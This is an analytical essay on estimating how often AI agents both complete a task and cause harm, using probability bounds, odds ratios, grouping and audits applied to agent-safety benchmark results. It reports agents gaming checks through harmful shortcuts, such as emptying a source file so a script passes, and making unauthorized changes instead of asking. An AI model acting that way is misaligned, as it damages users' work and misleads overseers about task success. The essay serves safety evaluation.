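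On VeriHarm-Bench and in *AgentS4D*, the success and harm rates alone show that more than half of all runs were harmful successes. These lower limits are unusually high because the evaluators designed the tasks to provoke harm.

### Different agents on the same tasks

The pooled SABench figures combine 11 models. The table below gives each model's results as counts out of 201 runs. These counts match the published percentages and add up to the published totals of 337 harmful runs and 252 harmful successes.

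| Model | Successes | Harmful runs | Range for harmful successes | Independence value | Observed harmful successes | Harmful failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 182 | 52 | 33 to 52 | 47.1 | 46 | 6 of 19 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 176 | 48 | 23 to 48 | 42.0 | 40 | 8 of 25 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 181 | 38 | 18 to 38 | 34.2 | 24 | 14 of 20 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 172 | 37 | 8 to 37 | 31.7 | 24 | 13 of 29 |
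| GPT-5.4-mini | 180 | 35 | 14 to 35 | 31.3 | 22 | 13 of 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 176 | 27 | 2 to 27 | 23.6 | 18 | 9 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 192 | 25 | 16 to 25 | 23.9 | 20 | 5 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 185 | 25 | 9 to 25 | 23.0 | 21 | 4 of 16 |
| GLM-5 | 179 | 24 | 2 to 24 | 21.4 | 15 | 9 of 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 177 | 15 | 0 to 15 | 13.2 | 13 | 2 of 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 172 | 11 | 0 to 11 | 9.4 | 9 | 2 of 29 |

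Every model had fewer harmful successes than its independence value, but the size of the gap varies. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the gap is less than half a run, so either model would have been above its independence value if one harm had occurred in a successful run instead of a failed one. For Kimi K2.5 the gap is ten runs, and multiplying its success and harm rates would have overestimated its harmful successes by more than 40%. All the models attempted the same tasks, so 11 results in the same direction are weaker evidence than 11 separate experiments would be.

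The gaps also affect comparisons between models. GPT-5.4-mini caused harm in ten more runs than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it had only one more harmful success. Multiplying each model's success and harm rates would have predicted eight more.

The agreement among the SABench models doesn't extend to other test sets. Of the nine agents that Zhan and colleagues ran in simulation, five had fewer harmful successes than multiplying the success and harm rates predicts, and four had more. Two of the nine used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The one given a written description of the scene had more harmful successes than predicted (42.8% against 40.2%), and the one given images had slightly fewer (22.7% against 23.1%). The type of input an agent receives may be enough to change the sign of the difference, though the second difference is small.

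In *BeSafe-Bench*, after allowing for the faults in its main table, 11 of the 13 agents had fewer harmful successes than multiplying their success and harm rates would give. RoboBrain2.0, a model made for robots, had 57, almost exactly the 56.9 expected from multiplying. GPT-4-1106-Preview on a phone had more than expected, but only nine in total.

On VeriHarm-Bench, the agents failed so rarely that the sign of the dependence between success and harm means little. The percentages for Claude Opus 4.8 fit 148 successes and 110 harmful runs out of 150, so the number of harmful successes can only be 108, 109 or 110. The observed value is 108, the lower limit, because both of the agent's failures were harmful. This is the strongest negative dependence the two rates allow, but it could easily be chance, since two runs picked at random are both harmful about half the time when 73% of all runs are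 harmful.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are also less than one run below the number expected under independence. GPT-5.5-Pro is about three runs above it, which is why the pooled figure for the four agents is also above independence. GPT-5.5-Pro had only 16 failures, 6 of them harmful, so the difference could be due to chance.

### What the failed runs looked like

The mixed signs mean that failures were more often harmful than successes in some evaluations and less often in others. How the agents failed should therefore explain the difference.

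On SABench, one mistake can cause both a failure and a harm. If a user asks for a reply to the latest message and the agent replies to an older one, it has failed to send the requested reply and has sent an unauthorized one. Across all models, 36% of failures were harmful, compared with 13% of successes. For Kimi K2.5, 70% of failures were harmful.

But an agent can also fail by doing nothing. *Task Success Is Not Enough* counts runs in which the agent changed nothing, missed the goal and ended with a question, even though the request was clear. These runs make up 27 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 29 failures. Because they cause no harm, the model's harm rate is only 7% among failures, close to the 5% among successes. This is why multiplying its overall success and harm rates gives a good estimate of how often both occur in the same run.

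In *AgentS4D*, 71% of runs that completed the task were unsafe, against 28% of those that failed it. Some of this difference comes from the scoring. Missing records or technical faults prevented a reliable safety verdict in 128 runs, 117 of which had failed the task, and the published unsafe rate counts all 128 as not unsafe. Leaving them out reduces the number of harmful successes beyond what independence predicts by roughly half, from 162 to 87.

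Success and harm remain positively associated despite this problem. In the least favourable case, where all 117 failed runs were unsafe and the other 11 were safe, harmful successes would still exceed the number expected under independence by about 53 runs. A plausible reason for the remaining dependence is that an agent has to work through its material to finish the task and may meet the planted content on the way, while an agent that stops early may never reach it.

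Gemma 3 27B is a clearer case of an agent that is safe mainly when it fails. It had the highest safety rate of the nine agents that Zhan and colleagues tested, at 77.3%, but completed only 30.5% of attempts. It broke a safety rule in about half of its successes and 11% of its failures. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 24% of its successes and 52% of its failures. Someone choosing between them by overall safety rate would pick Gemma, although it was about twice as likely to break a rule when it succeeded.

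### Comparing two versions of an agent without r

The ranges can sometimes settle a comparison even without r, as with the two *SkillHarness* methods. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested two additions to the agent's instructions on 115 of its tasks. A "confirmation" policy told the agent to stop and ask before contacting anyone outside or changing anything the user had not named. A "preview" policy told it to list all its intended changes first. The paper gives success and harm rates for these tests but not the rate of harmful success, so the ranges below, in percent, are calculated from those two rates.

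| Model | Original instructions | Confirmation policy | Preview policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.0 to 18.3 | 0 to 5.2 | 4.3 to 13.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.1 to 25.2 | 0 to 12.2 | 7.0 to 20.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 21.7 to 24.3 | 0 to 7.0 | 8.7 to 13.0 |

For all three models, the highest possible rate of harmful success under the confirmation policy is below the lowest possible rate under the original instructions, so harmful success must have fallen. It fell by at least 8.8 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 6.9 for Kimi K2.5 and 14.7 for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The preview policy also lowered it for GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.5 Plus. For Kimi K2.5, the ranges overlap between 19.1% and 20.0%, so the success and harm rates alone leave a small chance that the preview policy made no difference or raised harmful success.

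The confirmation policy also lowered task success by 13 to 17 percentage points. Whether it was worthwhile depends partly on how it changed safe success. For Qwen 3.5 Plus, safe success was between 73.1% and 75.7% without the policy and between 77.3% and 84.3% with it, so it rose even though total success fell from 97.4% to 84.3%. For the other two models, the ranges with and without the policy overlap, so the records of individual runs are needed to determine whether safe success rose or fell.

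These conclusions are certain only for the runs in the experiment. GPT-5.4's total harm fell with the preview policy, but the drop was small enough that it could be due to chance.

### How the choice of tasks and scoring rules affects r

In 45 of the SABench tasks, the request is ambiguous and the agent should ask a question before changing anything. These tasks have no goal to check, so the program counts every run on them as a success. If the agent guesses, the run counts as a harmful success, even if the guess was correct. Such runs account for 192 of the 252 harmful successes. They don't explain the negative dependence, though. Without them there are 60 harmful successes, while multiplying the success and harm rates would predict about 125. The same 45 tasks are among the 115 in the policy experiment, so part of the fall in harmful success there came from agents that stopped guessing.

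The definition of harm can change r just as much. SABench counts unauthorized changes, which aren't always damaging. Only 169 of its 337 harmful runs had an effect visible outside the user's workspace. If only those count, q falls from 15.2% to 7.6%, so r can't exceed 7.6%, which is below the published 11.4%. People also reviewed a sample of the agents' changes to judge which ones the user had authorized. A clear majority of reviewers agreed on 78 changes, and their judgment matched the program's on 72 of those. Another 28 changes had no clear majority.

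Each VeriHarm-Bench task has a test that checks the final state of the files for one designated harm. It misses any other damage, as well as anything the agent did and later reversed. If the tests are otherwise accurate, the 58.2% is therefore a minimum when all kinds of harm are counted. The 60.7% upper limit doesn't apply to this broader harm, so r could be as high as the success rate of 95.1%. The tests probably also overcount harm in some cases. Human reviewers judged 4 of the 25 tasks they checked to be invalid, for instance because the instructions asked for the supposed harm or because the test didn't detect it properly.

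Using a model to write and score the tests adds another uncertainty. In *BeSafe-Bench*, GPT-5 helped create the planning tasks and judge the results, and it was also one of the agents tested. Its row in the first table is therefore less reliable than a row based entirely on fixed checks.

Rounding matters when the observed value is close to the value expected under independence. In GPT-5.4's published SABench rates, harmful success is 6.5% and the product of the success and harm rates is 6.6%, but rounding alone could produce that difference. The numbers of runs show that harmful success is below the product, by a fifth of a run. For Zhan and colleagues' agents, r is the difference between two rounded percentages and could be off by 0.1 point, too little to change any of the signs.

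The choice of tasks limits these results the most. Chen and colleagues kept a task only if it had already produced a harmful success, so their selection favours the outcome they measure. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan chose tasks that their agent could complete, and when it also completed all the altered versions, r had to equal q. The other evaluators also planted hazards or wrote traps. None of these rates estimates how often harmful success happens in ordinary work.

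Even the sign of the dependence may not carry over to a different mix of tasks. Suppose that one in ten of an agent's tasks is like those in SABench and that the agent never does harm on the rest. All harmful runs then come from the SABench-like tasks, so about 75% of them are successes, as on SABench. If the agent succeeds on 80% of the other tasks, its overall success rate is 81%, and harm is still less common among successes than among all runs. If it succeeds on only 70% of them, its overall success rate is 72%, and the dependence becomes positive even though the agent behaves the same way on the SABench-like tasks.

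## Narrowing the range with assumptions about how success and harm are related

At 90% success and 5% harm, the joint probability r can be anywhere from 0 to 0.05. A company that loses 300 from unnoticed harm in a successful run should use this agent only if r is below 0.02, and the two rates don't settle that. An assumption about how success and harm are related can settle it, because it rules out some of the tables that fit the two rates. The assumptions below run roughly from weakest to strongest. (The odds ratio is the odds of harm among successes divided by the odds of harm among failures.)

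| Assumption | Range for r | Worth using? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 0.05 | can't tell |
| At least 8% of runs end in refusal, with neither success nor harm | 0.03 to 0.05 | no |
| Negative dependence | 0 to 0.045 | can't tell |
| Positive dependence | 0.045 to 0.05 | no |
| Harm in at most 2% of successes | 0 to 0.018 | yes |
| Harm in at most 20% of failures | 0.03 to 0.05 | no |
| Odds ratio between 1/3 and 3 | about 0.038 to 0.048 | no |
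| Independence | 0.045 | no |

If two of these assumptions hold together, r must lie in both ranges. Combining constraints this way in models with many uncertain quantities requires a computer search. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) uses linear programming to find the most extreme results over every joint table with the given marginal probabilities. In its worked example, analyses that ignored or simplified the dependence gave narrower ranges of outcomes, so a narrow range is not evidence that the assumption behind it is true.

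### Runs that end in refusal

The weakest assumption requires no opinion about why an agent does harm. Some runs end with the agent declining the task before it has changed anything. Such a run is a safe failure, so if refusals make up a share z of all runs, safe failures make up at least z:

1 − p − q + r ≥ z.

The lower limit on r therefore rises to max(0, p + q − 1 + z). The upper limit stays at min(p, q).

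Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of runs, causes harm on 15% and refuses on 10%. If we ignore the refusals, the lower limit is zero, because all the harmful runs could be among the 20% that fail. But half of those failures are refusals, so only 10% of runs could be harmful failures. At least 5% of runs must then be harmful successes, and r is between 0.05 and 0.15.

Refusals can narrow the range a lot when they account for most failures. On SABench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 29 failures and 11 harmful runs, and based on the two rates alone, anywhere from 0 to 11 of the harmful runs could have been successes. But the model changed nothing in 27 of the failures, so only the other two could have been harmful. At least 9 of the harmful runs must therefore have been successes, and the actual number was 9.

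The constraint is wrong if some runs counted as refusals are harmful or successful. An agent may cause harm by editing several files before it declines to continue. A benchmark may also count a justified refusal as a success. Such runs are already in p, so also including them in z would make the lower limit too high.

The same reasoning works for any cell with a known minimum size. If we know from incident reports that at least 2% of runs were harmful failures, r is at most q − 0.02, which is 0.03 for the agent with a 5% harm rate.

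### Whether the dependence is positive or negative

Positive dependence puts r between pq and min(p, q), and negative dependence puts it between max(0, p + q − 1) and pq.

For the agent with 90% success and 5% harm, assuming positive dependence removes nine tenths of the range. Assuming negative dependence removes only one tenth, lowering the upper limit from 0.05 to 0.045, so it adds little assurance that harmful successes are rare. For an agent that usually fails, assuming negative dependence removes more of the range than assuming positive dependence. At 25% success and 5% harm, it lowers the upper limit from 0.05 to 0.0125.

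To justify assuming a positive or negative dependence between success and harm, a reader needs some account of how the harm comes about. The dependence can be positive because harm is a shortcut to success, as it was when the coding agent emptied the source file so that its script would pass the repeat-run requirement. Inactivity also makes the dependence positive, because an agent that does nothing neither succeeds nor causes harm.

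Harm and failure can also have a common cause, such as a misread request, which makes the dependence between success and harm negative. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) describes the same pattern in machinery, where one event, such as a fire or a flood, can disable several components at once. According to an engineering handbook it cites, such common-cause failures often outweigh random hardware failures.

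A small model shows how strongly each mechanism affects r. In every row below, the overall success rate is 90%, the overall harm rate is 5%, and success and harm are independent in the runs that the mechanism doesn't affect.

| Mechanism | r | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| In 2% of runs, the agent takes a harmful shortcut and succeeds | 0.047 | positive |
| In 5% of runs, the agent refuses and nothing happens | 0.047 | positive |
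| In 2% of runs, the agent misreads the request, fails and does harm | 0.028 | negative |
| Shortcuts in 2% of runs and misreadings in another 2% | 0.029 | negative |

In the last row, the shortcuts and the misreadings are equally common, but the dependence between success and harm is clearly negative. There are so few failures that a handful of harmful ones raises the harm rate among failures far above the rate among successes.

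The condition r ≥ pq is equivalent to r/q ≥ p, so the dependence is positive only if the share of harmful runs that succeed is at least as high as the agent's overall success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of its runs, and a reviewer finds that 40 of 50 harmful runs were shortcuts that completed the task. The dependence is negative because only 80% of the harmful runs succeeded, but the reviewer could easily mistake it for positive because most of them did.

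Evaluations that recorded both success and harm have found both positive and negative associations between them. A plausible explanation of some of the harms is therefore weak support for assuming one or the other, unless the reader can also argue that harm rarely arises in other ways.

### Limits on harm among successes or failures

If at most a share c of successes are harmful, then r ≤ cp. With c = 0.02, at most 1.8% of the example agent's runs are harmful successes, which is low enough to justify using the agent. This assumption lowers the upper bound only if c is below q/p, here 5.6%, because the two rates already guarantee that at most a share q/p of successes are harmful.

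If harm occurs in at most a share d of failures, harmful failures make up at most d(1 − p) of all runs. The remaining harm must occur in successful runs, so

r ≥ q − d(1 − p).

If harm occurs in at most a fraction d = 0.2 of failures, at most 2% of runs are harmful failures, so r is at least 0.03. This limit raises the lower bound on r only if d is below q/(1 − p), which is 50% here. If harm instead occurs in at least 20% of failures, r is at most 0.03.

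Activity logs can justify limits of this kind without anyone judging individual harms. Suppose the agent can do damage only by writing to a shared drive, and the logs show that 2% of its successful runs wrote to that drive. Then c is at most 0.02. If only a fifth of the failed runs changed anything, d is at most 0.2. The other four fifths of the failures make up 8% of all runs, so this is the same constraint as 8% refusals. The argument fails if the agent can do damage some other way, such as by sending an email, which the drive's log doesn't record.

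Limits taken from different sources can contradict each other, and using only one of them would hide the contradiction. With c = 0.02 and d = 0.2, r would have to be at most 0.018 and at least 0.03, which is impossible. Together, these limits allow an overall harm rate of at most 0.018 + 0.02 = 3.8%, so either one of the limits or the 5% harm rate must be wrong.

### Why a correlation is hard to guess

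A forecaster might prefer to say how strong the relationship is, for instance "a modest correlation of 0.3". For two yes-or-no outcomes, the correlation is the phi coefficient:

phi = (r − pq) / √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

At 90% success and 5% harm, the square root is about 0.065. The lowest and highest possible values of r give phi values of about −0.69 and 0.08. A correlation of 0.3 is therefore impossible for this agent. It would require r to be about 0.065, or 65 harmful successes in 1,000 runs, but only 50 of those runs are harmful.

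The limits on phi depend on the success and harm rates. *A Linear Relationship between Correlation and Cohen's Kappa for Binary Data* (2024) shows that phi can reach 1 only if the two rates are equal and −1 only if they add to 1. Phi can cover the whole range from −1 to 1 only when both rates are 50%. Most people would read a phi of 0.08 as almost no relationship, but for the example agent it means that every harm occurs in a successful run.

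Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, illustrate the problem with records from a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93. Two of the 199 vaccinated patients died, compared with 19 of the 158 unvaccinated patients. The phi coefficient between vaccination and recovery is 0.23, but it could not have been higher than 0.28 because recovery was much more common than vaccination. They conclude that phi measures how close two events are to being the same event, which makes it useful for checking a classifier's predictions against the truth but a poor measure of dependence.

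Ferson and colleagues warn that an analyst can generally infer little from a correlation about how two quantities are related. Two yes-or-no outcomes are an exception, because p, q and phi together determine r exactly. The difficulty is choosing a sensible value for phi.

Cole's coefficient, which Pohle and colleagues recommend, is easier to guess. It divides r − pq by the largest size that difference could have in the same direction, so it is always −1 at the lower Fréchet bound, 0 at independence and 1 at the upper bound. For the example agent, a coefficient of 0.5 puts r at 0.0475, halfway between 0.045 and 0.05, and a coefficient of −0.5 puts it at 0.0225.

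*A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Multi-Agent RL for Interpretability and Probabilistic Decision Making* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar scale, J, in a system that divides electrical power among parts of a computer chip. J also runs from −1 to 1, but its formula draws a parabola through the lower bound, pq, and the upper bound. By itself, the formula can give impossible results. For the example agent, J = 0.5 gives r = 0.0525, more than the harm rate. The parabola stays within the bounds only if pq lies in the middle half of the range between them, and for an agent that usually succeeds and rarely does harm, pq is close to the upper bound.

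### Limits on the odds ratio

The odds of harm among successes are r/(p − r), and among failures they are (q − r)/(1 − p − q + r). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds ratio:

ψ = r(1 − p − q + r) / ((p − r)(q − r)).

It is 1 under independence, above 1 for positive dependence and below 1 for negative dependence. To find r from an assumed ψ, multiply both sides by the denominator and collect the terms:

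(ψ − 1)r² − [1 + (ψ − 1)(p + q)]r + ψpq = 0.

If ψ is 1, this reduces to r = pq. Otherwise it is a quadratic equation. With S = 1 + (ψ − 1)(p + q), the solution is

r = [S − √(S² − 4ψ(ψ − 1)pq)] / (2(ψ − 1)).

The quadratic's second solution has a plus sign before the square root. Hino, Kato and Emura (2026), in *A bivariate cure copula model with zero-inflated gamma frailty for right-censored data*, prove that it is never a valid probability here. It is negative when ψ is below 1 and larger than p and q allow when ψ is above 1. The solution with the minus sign always lies within the Fréchet bounds. The method dates from the 1960s. *A bivariate logistic regression model based on latent variables* (2019) credits the equation to Plackett and its solution as a quadratic to Mardia.

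For the example agent, ψ = 3 gives S = 2.9 and r = (2.9 − √7.33)/4, which is about 0.048. With ψ = 1/3, r is about 0.038. The table shows what these values mean for the two groups of runs.

| Odds ratio | r | Harm among successes | Harm among failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.027 | 3.0% | 23.4% |
| 1/3 | 0.038 | 4.2% | 11.8% |
| 1 | 0.045 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 0.048 | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 0.049 | 5.5% | 0.6% |

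The formula can also be solved for the odds ratio, which is about 1/19 at the company's break-even point of r = 0.02. So the company doesn't have to choose a precise value for the odds ratio. If it is confident that the odds of harm are no more than about 19 times as high among failures as among successes, it should reject the agent.

An odds ratio is easier than a correlation to carry over from one agent to another. Hino and colleagues point out that a fixed correlation is generally unsuitable when the marginal probabilities vary, because the range of possible correlations varies with them. Suppose an older agent had 50% success, 50% harm and a joint probability of 0.325. Its phi coefficient would be 0.3, which is impossible for the new agent. Its odds ratio would be about 3.4, which gives the new agent a valid r of 0.048.

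Lin (2026), in *A Sklar-Type Decomposition for Positive Binary Distributions and a Gibbs Interpretation*, explains why this always works. Multiplying a whole row or column of the table by a positive number changes the success and harm rates, but the multipliers cancel in the odds ratio. For example, a log that keeps every failure but only a random tenth of the successes has the wrong success and harm rates, but its odds ratio is still right, apart from sampling error. Lin also proves that any positive odds ratio, together with any two marginal probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, gives exactly one table without empty cells.

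But this is a fact about arithmetic, and a new agent's odds ratio may differ from the older agent's. The older agent's odds ratio is good evidence about the new one's only if the two agents tend to succeed, fail and do harm for similar reasons.

Limits of 1/3 and 3 may also be too narrow. On SABench, Kimi K2.5 did harm in 24 of 181 successes and 14 of 20 failures, an odds ratio of about 1/15. Assuming an odds ratio between 1/3 and 3, its separate success and harm rates would have implied 30 to 36 harmful successes, more than the actual 24. In the household-robot tests, Gemma 3 27B had an odds ratio above 7. Wider limits are safer, and for the example agent, raising the upper limit on the odds ratio from 3 to 10 adds only about 0.001 to r at the top of the range.

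### Measures that can reverse a comparison

When agents are compared by how strongly success and harm are related, the ranking can depend on the measure used. An agent with success and harm rates of 50% and r = 0.3 has a phi coefficient of 0.2, while the example agent has a phi of 0.08 when all its harm occurs in successful runs. By phi, the first agent's dependence is stronger, although only 60% of its harms occur in successful runs.

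Bhardwaj and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in real data. They studied joint failures of two agents instead of success and harm, but the tables have the same form. They tested three pairings, each on 6,000 missions in which one agent passed its work to another. The first agent always used the same Mistral model. The second used that model, a smaller Mistral model, or a model from a different company.

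| Second agent | Both failed, among missions where at least one did | Phi | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 90% | 0.92 | about 780 |
| Smaller model, same company | 74% | 0.75 | about 130 |
| Model from a different company | 79% | 0.82 | about 107 |

By the first two measures, the agents' failures were more closely related when the second model came from a different company than when it was the smaller Mistral model. By the odds ratio, they were slightly less closely related, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance. The smaller model failed much more often than its partner (51% of missions against 39%), and phi cannot exceed about 0.79 with those rates. Phi could have reached 0.98 for the pair from different companies, whose failure rates were nearly equal.

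By all three measures, two copies of the same model were the most likely to fail together. The choice of measure affected only how the other two pairings compared. Bhardwaj and colleagues disclose that they had registered a different measure in advance and decided to lead with the odds ratio after seeing the reversal.

The odds ratio is unreliable when a cell is empty or nearly empty. In another test, Grok 4.5 was the first agent, and it never failed without the second agent failing too. That empty cell would make the odds ratio infinite, so Bhardwaj and colleagues added 0.5 to the mission count in every cell. The result was nearly 1,500, the highest in the study, but it is based on only 33 joint failures. They advise against comparing its size with the study's other odds ratios. The odds ratio is also unstable for an agent with very few harmful failures, because one extra run can change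 it severalfold.

### Why more data can make a fitted model worse

The strongest assumptions give a single value of r for any p and q. Independence is the simplest. An analyst can also choose a copula, a function that combines separate probability distributions into a joint one, and fit it to the data. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that a confidence bound from a wrongly chosen model can become less reliable as the sample grows. The model's error has a fixed size, but the margin for sampling error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of runs, so it eventually becomes too small to cover the model's error.

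This was tested on simulated groups of three agents, each 60% reliable. All three agents succeeded 33.0% of the time, but the fitted model estimated 39.2%. The model matched each agent's reliability and how often each pair succeeded together, so the error could not be detected from the data it used. Its lower confidence bound should have been at or below the true figure in 95% of simulations.

| Runs in each simulation | Bound valid, wrong model | Bound valid, right model |
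|---|---|---|
| 250 | 36% | 95% |
| 500 | 7% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 94% |

A bound that assumed no particular form of dependence was valid in all 1,600 simulations, but it was looser than necessary.

A reader with only a success rate and a harm rate is even less likely to notice a bad model, because independence and any fixed odds ratio can fit every possible pair of rates. Suppose the example agent's true r is 0.02, but an analyst assumes independence and multiplies the measured rates. With 100 runs, a typical 95% interval for the product is about 0.008 to 0.082, which includes the true value. With 10,000 runs, it is about 0.041 to 0.049. The analyst would then be confident that r is at least about 0.041, more than twice its true value, while the Fréchet range of roughly 0 to 0.05 would still include 0.02.

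## Narrowing the range with more data

The company that loses 300 from unnoticed harm could find out whether r is below its break-even point of 0.02 by recording both success and harm for every run. Less data can also be enough, such as separate rates for each type of task or a check of a few dozen runs.

### Bounding r within each group of tasks

Suppose the company knows the success and harm rates for each type of task. It can calculate the Fréchet bounds within each group (statisticians call it a stratum) and then average them, weighting each group by its share of the runs. If group i has share wᵢ, success rate pᵢ and harm rate qᵢ, then r lies between

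Σ wᵢ max(0, pᵢ + qᵢ − 1) and Σ wᵢ min(pᵢ, qᵢ).

This range is never wider than the one from the overall rates. In every group, min(pᵢ, qᵢ) is at most pᵢ and at most qᵢ, so its weighted average is at most Σ wᵢpᵢ = p and at most Σ wᵢqᵢ = q. The new upper limit therefore can't exceed min(p, q). Similarly, max(0, pᵢ + qᵢ − 1) is at least 0 and at least pᵢ + qᵢ − 1 in every group, so the new lower limit is at least max(0, p + q − 1). The new limits are also sharp, because each group's joint probability can take any value in its own range regardless of the others.

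The table splits the company's agent into two groups in three different ways. The overall rates are 90% and 5% each time.

| Shares of runs | Success and harm, first group | Success and harm, second group | Range for r | Worth using? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 95% and 2% | 85% and 8% | 0 to 0.05 | can't tell |
| 80% and 20% | 99% and 4% | 54% and 9% | 0.024 to 0.05 | no |
| 90% and 10% | 99% and 1% | 9% and 41% | 0 to 0.018 | yes |

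In the second row, 4% of the runs in the larger group do harm but only 1% fail, so at least 3% of that group's runs, or 2.4% of all runs, must be harmful successes. In the third row, most of the harm occurs on tasks where the agent rarely succeeds, so little of it can occur in successful runs.

The first split doesn't narrow the range. Whenever every group has q ≤ p and p + q ≤ 1, each group's range runs from 0 to its own harm rate, and the endpoints average to 0 and q, the same as before the split. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding*, prove that splitting never widens the range. They also say that the range stays the same only if the rates are equal in every group, but the first row is a counterexample. To narrow the range, the company needs a group where harm is more common than failure or more common than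 success, and at least one other group where it isn't.

Most work on these grouped bounds comes from research on medical and social programmes, where the two outcomes are a person's result with a treatment and their result without it. Nobody can observe both for the same person. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, bounds the share of people whom a change makes worse off. In Mueller and Pearl's drug trial, these are the patients who die with the treatment but would survive without it. Knowing more about the people narrows the range, but Kallus proves that it shrinks to a single value only if, in every group, at least one of the two outcomes is the same for everyone. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) narrows the range further by assuming limits on the phi coefficient within each group. Evaluators of agents have an easier problem because they can go back to a run and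 check both outcomes.

### SABench by task type

In SABench, all 495 runs on the 45 ambiguous tasks count as successes, so the 192 harmful runs among them are all harmful successes. The other 1,716 runs include 1,477 successes and 145 harmful runs, so between 0 and 145 of them are harmful successes. Adding the two groups gives a range of 192 to 337 harmful successes.

| How the 2,211 runs are grouped | Fewest harmful successes | Most harmful successes |
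|---|---|---|
| One group | 98 (4.4%) | 337 (15.2%) |
| By model | 125 (5.7%) | 337 (15.2%) |
| By whether the task is ambiguous | 192 (8.7%) | 337 (15.2%) |
| By both | 198 (9.0%) | 337 (15.2%) |

The actual number was 252. Grouping never lowers the upper limit here, because successes outnumber harms in every group. For individual models the gain can be much larger. The range for GPT-5.4 was 0 to 15 harmful successes, and separating its ambiguous tasks narrows it to 12 to 15. (These counts follow from the published percentages. The actual number was 13.)

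But this gain comes from SABench's definition of success. The benchmark could instead have counted a guess on an ambiguous task as a failure, since the agent should have asked. The 192 harmful successes would then be harmful failures. The success rate would fall from 89.2% to 80.5%, the harm rate would stay at 15.2%, and r would fall from 11.4% to 2.7%, with no change in what the agents did. The formula for grouped bounds would give a range of 0 to 15.2%. Knowing that a guess can't count as a success would narrow this to 0 to 6.6%, which doesn't overlap the original 8.7% to 15.2%. The 11.4% therefore mostly measures how often agents act when they should ask, and much less how often they finish a job and damage something along the way. Some of the ambiguity labels are also debatable. *Task Success Is Not Enough* reports that when people judged a sample of the instructions, a majority agreed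 that the agent should ask first on 10 of 13 tasks labelled ambiguous.

Separate rates for each group also let a reader adjust for a different mix of tasks. About 22% of SABench's tasks are ambiguous. If only 5% of a company's requests were ambiguous and the rates within each group stayed the same, r would be between 1.9% and 10.0%.

Grouping tasks doesn't necessarily improve an estimate that assumes independence. Multiplying the overall success and harm rates gives an estimate of 301 harmful successes. Doing this separately for each of the two task types gives a total of 317, which is further from the actual 252.

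### Too many groups

Splitting tasks into groups with few runs each can make the range look narrower than it is, through chance alone. Suppose every type of task has a true success rate of 90% and a true harm rate of 5%, so that grouping gains nothing and the true lower limit is 0. The company measures success on 10 runs of each type and harm on 10 other runs. Some groups will by chance have more harms than failures. These groups add a positive amount to the average, and the rest add zero. The calculated lower limit therefore averages about 0.022, and a company with a break-even point of 0.02 would reject the agent because of noise.

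If the company scores the same 10 runs for both success and harm, the calculated range is correct for those runs, but it can still be wrong about the agent's long-run rates.

*Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (Ji, Lei and Spector, 2023) explains that coarse groups discard information, while a model that estimates the rates in fine groups can produce invalid limits if the model is wrong. For randomized experiments, the paper offers a method whose limits are too wide on average, rather than too narrow, when the model is bad. A simpler safeguard for someone working from a published table is to choose a few large groups before looking at the results.

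### Checking both outcomes on a sample

The company could also pick successful runs at random and check them for harm, which estimates r/p directly. Suppose it audits 300 successes and finds that 3 were harmful. The estimate of r/p is then 1%, and multiplying by the 90% success rate gives an estimate of 0.9% for r.

The exact 95% (Clopper–Pearson) interval for 3 harms in 300 is 0.21% to 2.89%. An audit of this size would find three or fewer harms only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 2.89%, and three or more only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 0.21%. Multiplying by 0.9 puts r between 0.19% and 2.6%. This range is about half as wide as the original but still includes the break-even point of 2%. An audit twice as large with the same share of harms, 6 in 600, would bring the upper limit on r just below 2%.

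Auditing successes isn't always the most efficient choice. If the company also knows the overall harm rate, it can audit failures and find r by subtraction:

r = q − (1 − p) × (harm rate among failures).

Only 10% of runs fail, so an error in the estimated harm rate among failures changes the estimate of r by only a tenth as much. Suppose 40 of 100 audited failures were harmful. The exact interval for that rate is 30.3% to 50.3%, so harmful failures make up between 3.03% and 5.03% of all runs, and r is between 0 and 1.97%. This range is entirely below the break-even point, whereas the range from auditing 300 successes was not.

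A list of the harmful runs is better still, because the company then only has to find out how many of them succeeded. If 10 of 50 did, the exact interval for r/q is 10.0% to 33.7%, which puts r between 0.5% and 1.7%.

The table compares the designs for an agent with 90% success, 5% harm and a true r of 1%. The last column gives the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate of r.

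| Runs audited | Rate estimated | Other rates needed | Standard error of r with 100 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | r/p | p | 0.94 points |
| Failures | (q − r)/(1 − p) | p and q | 0.49 points |
| Harmful runs | r/q | q | 0.20 points |
| All runs | r | none | 0.99 points |

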